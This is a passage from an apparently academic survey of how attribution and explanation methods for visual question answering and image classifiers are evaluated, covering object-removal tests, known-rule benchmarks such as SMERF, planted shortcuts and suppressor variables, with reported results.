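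Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain why readers easily confuse what a model used with its reasons for a decision. People explain behaviour partly by its causes and partly by the beliefs and goals behind it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". When they see part of an input highlighted, they infer a purpose as well as a cause. They may take highlighted words to be evidence for the decision, a summary the model made before deciding, or everything that influenced the decision, and the highlighting doesn't show which is right.

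To illustrate the problem, they use models that work in two stages. One component selects words from a text, and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation, because the second component had no other input. But suppose a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and adds that the reviewer was disappointed by its length. The first component might detect "Iran", which was common in negative reviews, and pass on only the word "disappointed" to get a negative prediction. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then have changed the prediction, even though the second component saw only "disappointed".

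On images, a mask can confirm which location a model used, but not which property of that location. Imagine two models that answer "metal" to the question about the blue sphere. Model A bases its answer on how shiny the sphere's surface is. Model B learned from scenes in which every blue sphere happened to be metal, so it uses how blue the surface is and ignores the shine. Both give equal weight to every pixel of the sphere and no weight to anything else. Their attribution maps are identical and perfectly faithful, and both have a mass accuracy and a rank accuracy of 1. But only model A has answered the question, since model B would also call a blue rubber sphere metal.

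Stammer and colleagues trained a network much like model B on images of handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, so a network could recognise it by colour alone. The network got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images, where the colours no longer matched. When it was shown a zero in the colour of the training nines, it answered nine. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, which was the right place, but didn't show that colour was the problem. Stammer and colleagues compare such maps to a child who points at something but can't say why it matters.

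They then tried to correct the network that had learned to rely on grey cubes. During training, they penalised it when its Grad-CAM maps differed from masks of the objects that defined each class. The maps improved and clearly picked out relevant objects, but accuracy on the test images rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%. On a larger version of the task, with seven classes, the same penalty raised accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%, so better-placed attention can help. In the three-class version, however, the network's maps could match the masks while it still relied on the colour of the cube.

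Explanations based on object properties worked better. Stammer and colleagues built a second model that first turns the image into a list of objects with their shapes, sizes, colours and materials, and then classifies the scene from the list. They could apply Integrated Gradients to the entries in the list, so "grey" and "cube" received separate scores. This model also learned the shortcut at first and reached 81.71% on the test images. After they corrected its explanations at the level of properties, it reached 91.31%.

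Two models can also use the same properties of the same objects in different roles. Suppose a scene has a red cube to the left of a red sphere, and the question is "What color is the cube left of the sphere?" One model locates the sphere, then the cube to its left, and outputs the cube's colour. Another locates the cube, then the sphere to its right, and outputs the sphere's colour. Both answer "red", and both use the two objects in the Unique mask. A map that gives the objects equal importance doesn't show which one was the reference point and which one supplied the answer. The second model's mistake would produce a wrong answer only in a scene where the colours differ.

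In practice the maps are often less informative than this. Kim and colleagues trained networks to follow seven rules, and Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in their sample images, whichever rule the network followed. Some of those objects had no part in the rule, so the maps were faulty. The maps of models A and B don't have this fault, so a better attribution method would not distinguish them.

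The right change to the image could show which property of the blue sphere each model used. Covering the sphere would remove both its colour and its shine, so it could show only that each model used the sphere. If someone painted the sphere grey and left it shiny, model A would still answer "metal" and model B would lose its only cue, the colour.

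## Removing objects to test whether the model used them

Researchers can test whether a model used an object by removing the object from the image and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the object probably affected the original answer. The test doesn't need an attribution map, and its result depends on the model, unlike a mask.

### Necessary and sufficient objects

A set of objects is necessary for a model's answer if the answer changes when they are gone, and sufficient if the answer stays the same when only they are left. Let A be all the objects in the scene, S the set under test, and f(X) the model's answer when the scene contains only the objects in X:

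S is necessary if f(A without S) ≠ f(A)

S is sufficient if f(S) = f(A)

The counterfactual labels discussed earlier applied a similar idea to the true answer. Here f is the trained model, whose answers may be wrong.

Neither test is much use alone. A model that ignores the image always gives the same answer, so every set of objects is sufficient and none is necessary. A model that changes its answer after any change to the picture makes every object look necessary.

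In the earlier scene with two red cubes, a competent model answers "yes" to "Are there any red cubes?" if either cube is present. Each cube is therefore sufficient and neither is necessary, but removing both changes the answer. A model that stops searching at the first red cube gives the same results, because without that cube it finds the other. Removing one object at a time would wrongly suggest that the model used neither.

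When a question is about a single object, removing that object leaves the question with no true answer, but the model must still answer. Asked "What material is the blue sphere?" after the sphere is removed, a model that guesses between metal and rubber will repeat its original answer half the time, and the sphere will look unnecessary even though the model had used it. When there are few possible answers, a changed answer is therefore better evidence than an unchanged one.

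### Erasing objects from photographs

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, ran removal tests on a large set of ordinary photographs. They used a neural network that erases an object and fills the gap with plausible background. In their main experiment, they erased objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned. If the question was about the colour of a surfboard, for example, they might erase the person next to it. Erasing such an object should not change the right answer, so the model's answer should not change either.

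They used only questions on which all ten human annotators had given the same answer. They avoided removing objects that covered 10% or more of the image, because the network filled large gaps badly. They also avoided removing objects that overlapped much with anything the question mentioned. This left 108,239 edited test items, which they gave to three models of that period. One was a simple network, one used attention to weight parts of the image, and one split the question into steps and handled each with a separate module.

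| Percentage of answers | Simple | Attention | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on original photographs | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Changed after the edit | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Some of the changed answers suggest that the models had been looking at the wrong object. When asked what a set of shelves was made of, all three models correctly answered "glass", but changed their answer after the glass vases on the shelves were removed. They may have been reporting the material of the vases. Similarly, erasing a pink umbrella helped models name the correct colour of a balloon.

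Agarwal and colleagues consider the changes from wrong to right especially informative. The models choose from 3,000 answers, so a random disturbance should produce the right one in only about 0.013% of cases, compared with the 6.9% the researchers found for the simple network. But a disturbed model doesn't choose evenly among those answers. On a yes/no question, for example, a model that switches from the wrong option to the other is always right.

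Their rule for irrelevance is also too simple, because an object can be good evidence without being mentioned. After they erased the ball from a photograph of a soccer field, all three models changed their answer to tennis. The models should also have used the field and the players, but using the ball to identify the sport was not a mistake.

Three people checked 4,960 of the edited items, and for 91% of them all three judged that the original answer was still right. Agarwal and colleagues drew this sample only from items where at least one model had changed its answer, about a quarter of the test set. The share is therefore probably higher across all the edits. However, the annotators judged whether the answer still held, and an edited image can pass that check and still be unlike the images a neural network was trained on.

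In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues erased one of the objects the model had to count. If the model had answered "four", it should now answer "three". The new answer was not one lower in 81.4% of cases for the simple network, 78.4% for the attention network and 78.9% for the modular one.

These figures include questions the models had already got wrong on the original photographs, where they counted correctly only 39% to 50% of the time. Among the counts that were right at first, by a rough calculation, 63% to 73% became wrong after the edit. This shows that the models counted badly, but it is weaker evidence of which objects they used. A model whose count drops from four to two when one object is erased fails the test, even though that object clearly affected its answer.

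### Keeping only the relevant objects

Reich, Putze and Schultz combined both kinds of test in one measure in 2023. They used GQA, a dataset that resembles CLEVR in having scene graphs and template-based questions, but with real photographs. Most of the models they tested take an image as a list of detected objects, each described by a string of numbers, so they could remove an object by leaving its entry off the list. They ran each question with all the objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer a passes if

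a(all) = a(relevant only) and a(all) ≠ a(irrelevant only)

Reich and colleagues' measure, Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), requires the relevant objects to be both sufficient and necessary for the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It assesses plausibility using annotations of relevant objects, and faithfulness using changes in the model's answers.

Older measures instead used the fall in the probability of the original answer, measured once with only the relevant objects left and once with only the irrelevant ones left. A well-grounded model should show a small fall in the first case and a large one in the second. Researchers usually averaged each measure separately over the dataset, and Reich and colleagues found that this hides an important failure. On many questions, one model kept its confidence with the relevant objects alone but also kept most of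 it without them, as it would if it ignored the image. However, FPVG misses any influence too weak to change the answer.

The table gives percentages for nine models. The last column is the share of correct answers that pass, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct with all objects | Correct with only irrelevant objects | All answers that pass | Correct answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
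| MAC | 59.2 | 44.3 | 22.6 | 26 |
| UpDn | 58.0 | 44.3 | 25.4 | 27 |
| UpDn + HINT | 58.0 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 28 |
| MCAN | 65.8 | 44.6 | 26.4 | 31 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 50.2 | 26.4 | 29 |
| MMN | 68.2 | 43.9 | 28.2 | 32 |
| DFOL | 57.5 | 36.7 | 30.2 | 35 |
| UpDn + VisFIS | 60.0 | 43.3 | 32.6 | 34 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 43 |

OSCAR+, the most accurate model, still answered half the questions correctly when all the relevant objects were removed. VLR and DFOL, which apply explicit logical steps to a description of the scene, passed more often than most of the other models despite their lower accuracy. HINT and VisFIS are training methods meant to make a model rely on relevant objects, but only VisFIS made much difference to UpDn.

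For every model, well over half of the correct answers failed the test, but failure doesn't always mean that the model hadn't used the relevant objects. If the question is "Is the car red?" and the car is blue, a model that used the car will answer "no". With the car removed, "no" is still a sensible answer, so the model fails the test. The annotations can also be incomplete. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a soccer player's jersey. If the annotation marks only one player, the "irrelevant" objects may include teammates in the same jersey.

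FPVG seems to measure something real, because answers that fail it hold up worse on unfamiliar data. Reich and colleagues trained models on a version of GQA in which some test questions have a different mix of answers from the training questions, so a model cannot rely on which answer is usually right. These are UpDn's accuracies, converted from the published ratios of correct to incorrect answers:

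| UpDn's answers | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass FPVG | 57% | 44% |
| Fail FPVG | 53% | 30% |

On familiar questions, UpDn was almost as accurate when it failed the test as when it passed, so a correct answer was weak evidence that the model had relied on the relevant objects. CLEVR-XAI infers such reliance from correct answers to familiar questions, although CLEVR's random scenes contain far fewer shortcuts than photographs do.

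Changing the answer mix doesn't remove every shortcut either. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, examined four test sets designed this way. In one, UpDn answered 44.6% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, but two thirds of those correct answers failed FPVG.

They then made the test stricter by changing the relevant object instead of removing it. If the answer to a question was "cat", they rewrote the cat's entry in the object list to describe a dog or a bird, and the model had to give the new answer. A model that guesses from the rest of the scene will almost always fail, because the rest hasn't changed. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 16.3%, while VLR reached 81.2%. UpDn rose to 64.4% after Reich and Schultz retrained it on images whose entries for relevant objects were always accurate. They suggest that models learn to ignore relevant objects partly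 because object detectors so often describe them wrongly.

### Which expert labels survive the test

An expert can mark where a disease is visible on a chest X-ray, but a model may recognise the disease from something else. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used image editing to find the cases where the model relied on the marked region. It started with 6,170 questions from three datasets, all in the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" Every image contained the finding, so the right answer was always "yes".

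For each of six vision-language models, they kept a question only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answers "yes".
2. The answer changes to "no" when an image-editing model for X-rays removes the finding from the region marked by experts.
3. The answer stays "yes" after two separate edits to everything outside that region, one meant to remove the finding and one meant to remove any abnormality.

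The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 1,880 items where the models answered directly and 2,060 where they reasoned step by step first. Because the filter depends on the model, each model has its own set of items. Only about 1.5% to 20% of the questions survived, depending on the model and dataset. These are the direct-answer results for ImaGenome, the dataset with the highest survival rates:

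| Model | Correct | Kept | Kept, as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 3.9% | 9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 84.7% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.5% | 6.9% | 9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.9% | 19.9% | 34% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 66.3% | 16.1% | 24% |

Gemma3-4B was the most accurate but had the lowest share of questions kept. A model that always said "yes" would have perfect accuracy here and no questions kept, so a tendency to say "yes" may explain much of Gemma3-4B's result. The two MedGemma models, which had medical training, had a much larger share of questions kept.

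Across all models and datasets, about one in ten correct answers remained in either mode. This fraction measures the gap between the objects experts labelled and the objects the models used more directly than accuracy does. A benchmark that relied only on correct answers and expert labels would also have included the other nine in ten. CLEVR-XAI relies on correct answers and masks in the same way.

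The models may have used the marked region in more than one case in ten. An answer may stay the same after that region is edited because the editor left traces of the finding or because other evidence was enough. An answer may also change after a background edit because the model is fragile. Xiong and colleagues report only the combined result of the second and third checks, so readers can't tell which check removed most of the questions.

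The figure also cannot be applied to CLEVR-XAI. A patient with one abnormality often has others, so an X-ray can contain many cues outside the marked region, whereas CLEVR's objects have random attributes. The X-ray models could also be right by answering "yes" every time, which would not work on CLEVR-XAI's simple questions. The gap on those questions is probably much smaller. It could be larger on complex questions, which a network can sometimes answer by counting objects, but the X-ray study gives no way to estimate it.

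### How existing methods scored

Xiong and colleagues then used the remaining items to test 11 existing attribution methods and one of their own, MedFocus. They converted each map into boxes and compared these with the experts' boxes using intersection over union (IoU). The table shows results for direct answers.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
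| Attention Rollout | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Asking the model for boxes | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Asking the model for regions, then outlining them | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
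| RISE | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MedFocus | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Gradient-weighted attention, the strongest existing method on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, seems to have drawn boxes around nearly the whole image. Its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the marked area on every dataset, and its IoU was almost exactly the share of the boxed area that experts had marked. So on those two datasets, no existing method did better than highlighting almost everything. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked regions are small, five methods did better than that, and Occlusion was well ahead of the rest.

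Part of the problem was the conversion to boxes, which kept only the highest 10% of each map's non-zero scores. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this threshold for three of the methods, the methods' average IoU rose from 0.13–0.20 to 0.25–0.26. That is still about the same as the average for gradient-weighted attention, and well below the 0.38 for MedFocus.

MedFocus divides an X-ray into 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the heart. It blacks out a box around each region, and around some pairs such as both lungs, then measures how much less probable the model's original output becomes. The box that causes the largest fall is the explanation. To check that the box's position mattered, Xiong and colleagues moved the chosen box to a place that didn't overlap its original position. The average probability of the original output was 0.57 with the moved box and 0.22 with the box over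 the chosen region.

A low IoU doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, even on the filtered items, because the model may have used only a small part of the marked region. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may use cues outside that region, as long as the background edits don't change its answer.

### How removal can mislead

An edit can make an irrelevant object look necessary, because the model may change its answer if the repaired patch looks unnatural. For the simple network that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the size of the erased object made little difference. About 7% of its answers went from right to wrong when the object covered less than 1% of the image, and 8.7% when it covered 9% to 10%. However, this result doesn't show how many answers would have changed after a repair to empty background.

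When they added edited photographs to the training data, the failure rate on the counting test fell from 84% to 60% for the simple network, from 78% to 53% for the attention network and from 77% to 52% for the modular one. Accuracy on the original photographs hardly changed, though it should have risen if the models had become much better at counting. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from edited images no longer being unfamiliar.

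An edit can also make a necessary object look unnecessary. Painting over a ball may leave its shadow or a smooth, ball-shaped patch, and the model may still recognise the ball. Deleting an entry from a list of detected objects avoids this, but neighbouring entries may describe overlapping parts of the image. Researchers must also match the annotated objects to the detected ones. Reich and Schultz got more accurate FPVG results in another paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), when they matched objects by what they are.

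Vision-language models often generate words partly at random, so the same model can describe an unedited picture differently on two occasions. A single comparison before and after an edit may reflect only this variation. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which used an image editor to remove objects, therefore collected five descriptions of each image.

Redundant evidence is a problem even with perfect edits. Removing all the relevant objects together helps with the two red cubes, and Xiong and colleagues also edited all the marked regions of a finding at once. This doesn't help when the other evidence is unlabelled. If an X-ray model could recognise a disease from either the marked region or a cue elsewhere, its answer would stay the same after both edits, and the filter would discard the question.

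The filter therefore favours cases where the evidence is concentrated in the marked region. Attribution methods may do better on those than on ordinary questions, where the evidence is spread out or duplicated. Xiong and colleagues note that global cues, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, may also be lost. But the filter didn't simply select small findings, since those that spanned more than two anatomical regions made up 27.8% of the original ImaGenome questions and 44.7% of those kept.

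A benchmark built by removal may also favour methods that work by removal. MedFocus looks for the region whose removal most affects the output, and the filter uses a similar test to identify regions that matter. But Occlusion and RISE also remove parts of the image, and both did worse than Grad-CAM on ImaGenome. They hide patches of 8 by 8 pixels, while MedFocus hides whole organs. MedFocus also takes its regions from ImaGenome, which may help explain why its lead was largest there. It barely beat Occlusion on VinDR-CXR.

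MedFocus's resemblance to the filter can't fully explain its results. If it did, MedFocus should have done best when it used the same kind of edit as the filter, but its average IoU fell from 0.38 with black boxes to 0.32 with the X-ray editor. The resemblance may still give MedFocus an advantage over methods based on gradients or attention.

### Rendering the scene again

Computer-rendered scenes avoid most of the editing problems. Researchers can delete an object from the scene graph and render the picture again, which also removes its shadow and reflections.

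*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) removes parts from cartoon-like birds. Each of its 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the software can leave out any of these parts when it renders a bird. The training images also included incomplete birds, labelled with every species that the remaining parts would fit, so a bird without a beak was not an unusual input for the network.

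To measure a part's importance, they removed it and recorded how far the network's score for the species fell. They then checked whether an attribution method ranked the parts in the same order. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have since extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

FunnyBirds also has a way to handle redundancy. Several different sets of parts may be enough to identify a species. If P is the set of parts that an explanation marks as important and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sufficient sets, the score is

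the largest value of |P ∩ Pᵢ| / |Pᵢ|

Suppose the wings alone identify a species, and so do the beak and tail together. An explanation scores 1 if it marks only the wings or only the beak and tail. For "Are there any red cubes?" in a scene with two red cubes, the same rule would accept an explanation that marks either one. An explanation that marks everything would also score 1, so Hesse and colleagues include a separate penalty for marking parts whose removal has little effect. The sufficient sets come from the design of the birds, so the score still depends on inferring what the network used from its correct answers. This requires a weaker assumption than a single mask does, because the network could have used any one of the sets.

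They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Most methods were fairly good at finding the important parts but poor at ranking those parts by importance. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks. Both results are reasons for caution about the CLEVR-XAI ranking.

CLEVR scenes can be re-rendered in the same way. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) trained a network to move objects into arrangements that would make a VQA model fail, and used the question program to reject any arrangement that changed the correct answer. One of the VQA models was a Relation Network with 93.2% accuracy, almost the same as that of the copy Arras and colleagues used.

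| Questions per attack | Relation Network's average accuracy | Accuracy in its worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| 100 | 85.5% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% |

The attacking network caused fewer mistakes when it had to handle more questions at once. But even a moderate number of mistakes shows that the Relation Network's answers sometimes depend on object positions that don't affect the true answer. An object detector still identified the same properties after the moves, so the mistakes didn't happen just because the new scenes were harder to see. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary scenes, because the attacks were designed to cause mistakes. It also doesn't show which objects caused the mistakes, since the attacks could move the target as well as the others.

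The test can also use removals that change the answer to the question. The software for *VICO* (2026), a method for training vision-language models, edits a CLEVR scene graph, renders the new image and runs the original question program again to get the new answer. It discards edits that make the question ambiguous. A similar procedure could test the Relation Network on the CLEVR-XAI questions. The 10,000 scenes contain about 65,000 objects, so removing each one in turn would require fewer new images than the original CLEVR dataset contains.

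Deleting objects would still produce some unfamiliar inputs. CLEVR scenes have at least three objects, so a scene with only the target would be unlike any in the training data. To test whether the target is sufficient, it would be better to keep it and replace the other objects with random ones. To test whether it is necessary, one could change the target property that the question asks about, for example from metal to rubber, and see whether the model's answer changes to match. The question would then always have a true answer.

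The results could help settle whether Integrated Gradients was wrong to put 26% of its importance on objects other than the target. It would look wrong if replacing those objects hardly changed the network's score for its answer.

Even then, removal wouldn't give each object's exact share of importance. Suppose part of the network's score is x × y, where x comes from the target and y from a neighbour, and removing an object sets its value to zero. Removing either object reduces the product to zero, so each appears responsible for all of it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring parts one at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, but the Relation Network was designed to process objects in pairs.

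## Models whose decision rule is known in advance

In removal tests, researchers take a trained model and try to find out what it used. They can also choose a decision rule first, train a model on images arranged so that no other rule fits the answers, check that the model follows it, and then score attribution maps against the objects in the rule. The rule doesn't have to be sensible, so the test can include models that rely on the wrong objects.

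### A letter and two boxes

The clearest example is SMERF, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background: the letter A or B, a box of 10 by 10 pixels (box 1) and a box of 4 by 4 pixels (box 2). Any of these may be missing, so there are three options for the letter (A, B or none) and two for each box, which gives 12 groups of images.

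Kim and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each of seven rules. In the table, a box "decides" if the answer is 1 when the box is present and 0 when it is absent. The letter "decides" if the answer is 1 for B and 0 for A.

| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simple | Box 1 decides |
| Simple | The letter decides |
| Complex | The answer is 1 only if both boxes are present |
| Complex | If box 2 is present, box 1 decides; otherwise the letter decides |
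| Complex | If box 1 is present, box 2 decides; otherwise the letter decides |
| Complex | If box 2 is present, the letter decides; otherwise box 1 decides |
| Complex | If box 1 is present, the letter decides; otherwise box 2 decides |

They then tested each network on unseen images from every group for which its rule gives an answer. Many groups differ in a single object, so comparing them shows whether adding a box or changing the letter affects the answer as the rule requires. Networks trained on the simple rules were right on every image, and the others were right on at least 90% of images in every group.

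In the pointing game and similar tests, a low score could mean either that the map doesn't match the model or that the model doesn't work as people expect. This check separates those two possibilities.

### Scores on simple and complex rules

The main score is the share of a map's importance that falls on the relevant objects, which is the same as mass accuracy. Kim and colleagues also measured the share on irrelevant objects. They counted a map as good if more than half of its importance was on the relevant objects. By their count, they tested ten methods, some in several versions, for 15 in all.

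On the simple rules, most methods assigned on average more than half of their attribution to the relevant object, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation. Even for the better methods, this share fell when the picture also contained an irrelevant object. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference image, passed in every group for both simple rules.

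All the methods did worse on the complex rules. None reached an average IoU of 0.5. Integrated Gradients, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT had an average share of importance just above one half, but they still failed in some groups. Only a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation passed in every group for any complex rule, and only on the rule that requires both boxes.

Under the rule in which box 2 decides the answer when box 1 is present, 13 of the 15 versions scored worst on images with box 1 and the letter B. The letter has no effect on the answer in these images, but most of the maps gave it more importance than the box.

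A score of one half is well above chance, since a uniform map would put only 2.4% of its importance on box 1. But object size makes high scores easy to get in some groups. If an image contains only the two boxes and box 1 determines the output, a map that highlights every object pixel equally scores 100/116, or 0.86, without reflecting the rule.

In CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients put 26% of its importance on objects other than the target. In SMERF, it also highlighted objects that had no effect on the answer, so at least part of that 26% could be an error by the method. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Kim and colleagues checked the networks' answers and not their scores, and an irrelevant box might slightly raise an answer's score without ever changing the answer.

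The same pattern appeared with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the networks were still 93% to 99% accurate, but every method's worst score was far below one half, even on the simple rules.

### Knowing the rule but not the steps

Even when a model's rule has been verified, it can be unclear which objects belong in the answer key. For example, under one rule, the answer depends on box 1 if box 2 is present and on the letter otherwise. If an image shows the letter A and box 2 but not box 1, the answer is 0. According to the key, an attribution map for this image should highlight box 2 and avoid the letter.

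Removing box 2 leaves the answer at 0 because the A is still there. Changing only the A to a B also leaves it at 0. Making both changes turns it to 1, so the letter and box 2 each have a responsibility of 1/2 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Adding box 1 is the only single change that affects the answer, but box 1 has no pixels to highlight because it isn't in the image.

The key marks box 2 because box 2 comes first in the rule. A network could give the same answers by starting with the letter. For an A, it would answer 1 only if both boxes were present, and for a B, it would answer 0 only if box 2 were present without box 1. A test on every group of images could not distinguish this network from one that starts with box 2, although their faithful maps might differ. The results for the simple rules and for the rule that requires both boxes are more secure because those rules don't have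 this problem.

Someone who sets a network's weights by hand knows both its answers and the steps it takes to reach them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set weights by hand because a trained network may ignore part of what its designers intended it to use. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a network on two images, one with two rectangles and one with two round objects, each with one object in the centre and one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It still got both right when only the edge objects were left, but it got only one right when only the central objects were left, which is no better than chance. Two training images are an extreme case, and the edge objects were in different corners, so the network could have told the images apart by the position of those objects alone.

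The hand-built network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and identifies which colour covers the most pixels among several patches. It detects each colour, then counts its pixels, so every patch pixel matters equally. Integrated Gradients failed the team's test when the reference image was black and passed when it matched the very dark grey background. CLEVR-XAI had shown a similar sensitivity to the choice of reference image, and here the correct attributions are known for certain.

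The team also built a version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They used it to check the insertion and deletion tests, which score a map by restoring or removing pixels. With the unpredictable behaviour, the correlation between the insertion test's ranking of methods and the ranking by the true key fell from 0.42 to 0.02. For the deletion test, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

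The drawback is a lack of realism. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023), which also uses a hand-built convolutional network, acknowledges the same limitation. A classifier written as a list of rules would be even easier to understand, but, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, it could test only methods that need just the model's inputs and outputs.

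### Planted shortcuts

Another option is to plant a shortcut in the training data and test whether the network learns it. Stammer and colleagues did this with the grey cubes in their dataset, CLEVR-Hans. They inferred that the network had learned the shortcut because its accuracy fell to 70.34% when the cubes had random colours.

The size of the fall in accuracy is consistent with a network that recognises the class with the cubes only when the cube is grey. If accuracy on the other two classes was close to 100%, accuracy on this class must have been about 11%, which is close to the one in eight (12.5%) chance that a randomly coloured cube is grey. Stammer and colleagues say that this class was the main difficulty, but the comparison is only rough without the accuracy for each class.

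Accuracy on a whole test set shows that a network often used the shortcut, but not on which images. A mask of the cube wouldn't identify those images either, because only the cube's colour is misleading. An attribution map can expose a shortcut by its location only if the shortcut is elsewhere in the picture.

A watermark on a photograph meets that condition, at least where it doesn't cover the animal. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three setups. In the first, the same faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, there was no watermark.

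They measured performance as the chance that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Networks trained with the misleading watermark reached 92% on similar images but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the evenly distributed watermark scored about 89% on all three sets of test images. The first group had therefore learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog.

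The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. Under all three training conditions, the average pixel in a watermarked area received about twice as much importance as the average pixel in the image. Whether an image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been misleading or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%. The researchers conclude that the maps mostly follow what stands out in an image rather than what the network has learned.

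That conclusion may be too strong. A network that has never seen a watermark can still react to one, and the performance of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images had one. Networks trained with the evenly distributed watermark may have learned to compensate for it. In both cases, a faithful map could highlight the watermark even though the watermark carries no information about the animal.

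In a further experiment, the researchers stored the same photographs with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones and retrained the networks. Performance was much the same, but one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation went from giving the watermarked area more importance than the same area without a watermark to giving it less. The networks' use of the watermark is unlikely to have reversed, so the change probably came from the attribution method. A version that treats positive and negative contributions separately, as the winner on CLEVR-XAI does, didn't show this reversal.

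*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how common the shortcut is by adding a coloured block, with one colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As the share rose, the networks became less accurate on images without the block, and the paper's own method gave less importance to the real content. The correlation between that accuracy and the importance given to the real content was 0.85 on one set of images and 0.82 on the other.

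### Parts of the image that help without being related to the answer

Part of an image can be useful to a model even if it contains no information about the answer. Statisticians call such a part a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress noise elsewhere.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a cube is pale or dark in scenes with varying light. The cube's shade is +1 if it is pale and −1 if it is dark. Its brightness in the image is its shade plus the light, and the floor's brightness is the light alone. The floor's brightness by itself carries no information about the cube's shade, but subtracting it from the cube's brightness gives the shade exactly.

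If the light is 3, a dark cube has a brightness of 2 and the floor has a brightness of 3. The difference is −1, so the network answers "dark". Setting the floor's brightness to 0 changes the difference to 2 and the answer to "pale". The plain gradient gives the cube and the floor equal importance. Gradient × Input gives them 2 and −3, so the floor receives 60% of the total if the evaluator ignores signs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a similar example with two variables and derives the importance that common attribution methods give to the suppressor.

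In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) looked for this effect in images. Their networks had to tell apart T and L shapes, or combinations of them, on noisy backgrounds. In some images they smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar values. A network can then use the pixels around a shape to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. In the easiest task, a linear model was right 89.7% of the time with ordinary noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter. This suggests that the model was using the surrounding pixels.

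The ground truth contains only the pixels of the shapes, so any importance a method assigns to the background counts as an error. Most of the 16 attribution methods tested scored lower when the background was smoothed noise. In two of the four tasks with this background, an edge detector that doesn't use the network scored higher than nearly all of them.

The researchers didn't verify which pixels the networks used. They chose the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy was at least 80%, scored only images that the networks classified correctly, and took the key from how they made the data. They acknowledge that a network might use only part of a shape, so they included mass accuracy among their measures. They don't make the same allowance for suppressors, because they define a feature as important only if it is related to the answer.

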